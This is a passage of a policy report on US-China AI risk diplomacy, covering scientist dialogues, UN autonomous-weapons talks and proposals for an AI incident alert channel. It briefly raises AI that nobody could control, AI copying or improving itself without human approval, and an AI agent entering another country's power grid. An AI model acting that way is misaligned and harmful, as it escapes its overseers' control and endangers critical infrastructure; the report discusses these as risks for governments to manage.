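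NIPP's warning matters for a future treaty that limits AI, but the present commitments leave little to cheat on. China gains no advantage over the United States by ignoring an alert about its own networks. The Center for American Progress argues that the talks require mutual self-interest, not trust. Both governments want to avoid a war that neither chose, and both would lose from an AI that nobody could control. These shared interests should be enough to sustain an alert channel, though probably not a limit on the pace of AI development.

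### Scientists' talks and the United Nations

Researchers from both countries began discussing the risk of losing control of AI before their governments did. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither government has adopted that rule, and companies in both countries now want to use AI to help build newer AI.

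The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on military AI since 2019. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates measures that make an AI-driven military crisis less likely from those that reduce the harm if one occurs. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao argues in reply that confidence-building measures will need to move beyond the security dilemma.

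Unofficial talks can carry messages when official contact is difficult, though they can't bind a government. Freeman and McFarland credit such talks with part of the success in 2020, because the talks passed China's fears on to the Pentagon. They also report that unofficial talks have lost support in Washington, where the US Institute of Peace, their former employer, has closed.

After 13 years of discussion, governments at the United Nations agreed on November 21, 2026, to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, but that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks run by consensus, so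 Washington, Beijing and Moscow could each block the result.

A UN text could still help the United States and China by defining terms such as "human control", which their own statements leave vague. But it could also contain a definition as narrow as the one China proposed in 2022, which would cover few real weapons.

### What experts propose next

Experts disagree about which subject the dialogue should take up first. CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre, recommends preventing misuse by non-state groups, starting with hacking and biological weapons. This matches the protocol that Bessent described in May and doesn't require either army to reveal anything. But both countries' spies use the same hacking skills that criminals want, so officials may share little about them.

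CNAS (2026) considers military AI the easiest subject to negotiate, because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. Military AI also bears more directly on the risk of war. The two militaries could negotiate their memorandum while civilian officials discuss AI misuse.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Politics can easily interrupt such talks. Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and they didn't resume until 2024. Freeman and McFarland therefore suggest adding quiet contacts that are less tempting to suspend, and a non-partisan American coordinator who would stay in the job when a new president takes office.

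Amodei proposed a more ambitious series of steps to the UN Security Council in September. Countries would start with a ban they could all accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

Most of this will take time, but Washington and Beijing could make the incident channel more useful within weeks. They could name the people who will answer it, agree on a few incidents that always require a warning, such as an AI agent entering the other country's power grid, and rehearse how to respond. They could also send regular test messages, as American and Soviet hotline operators did every hour, often using passages of literature, so that each side knew the line worked and someone was reading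 the messages.
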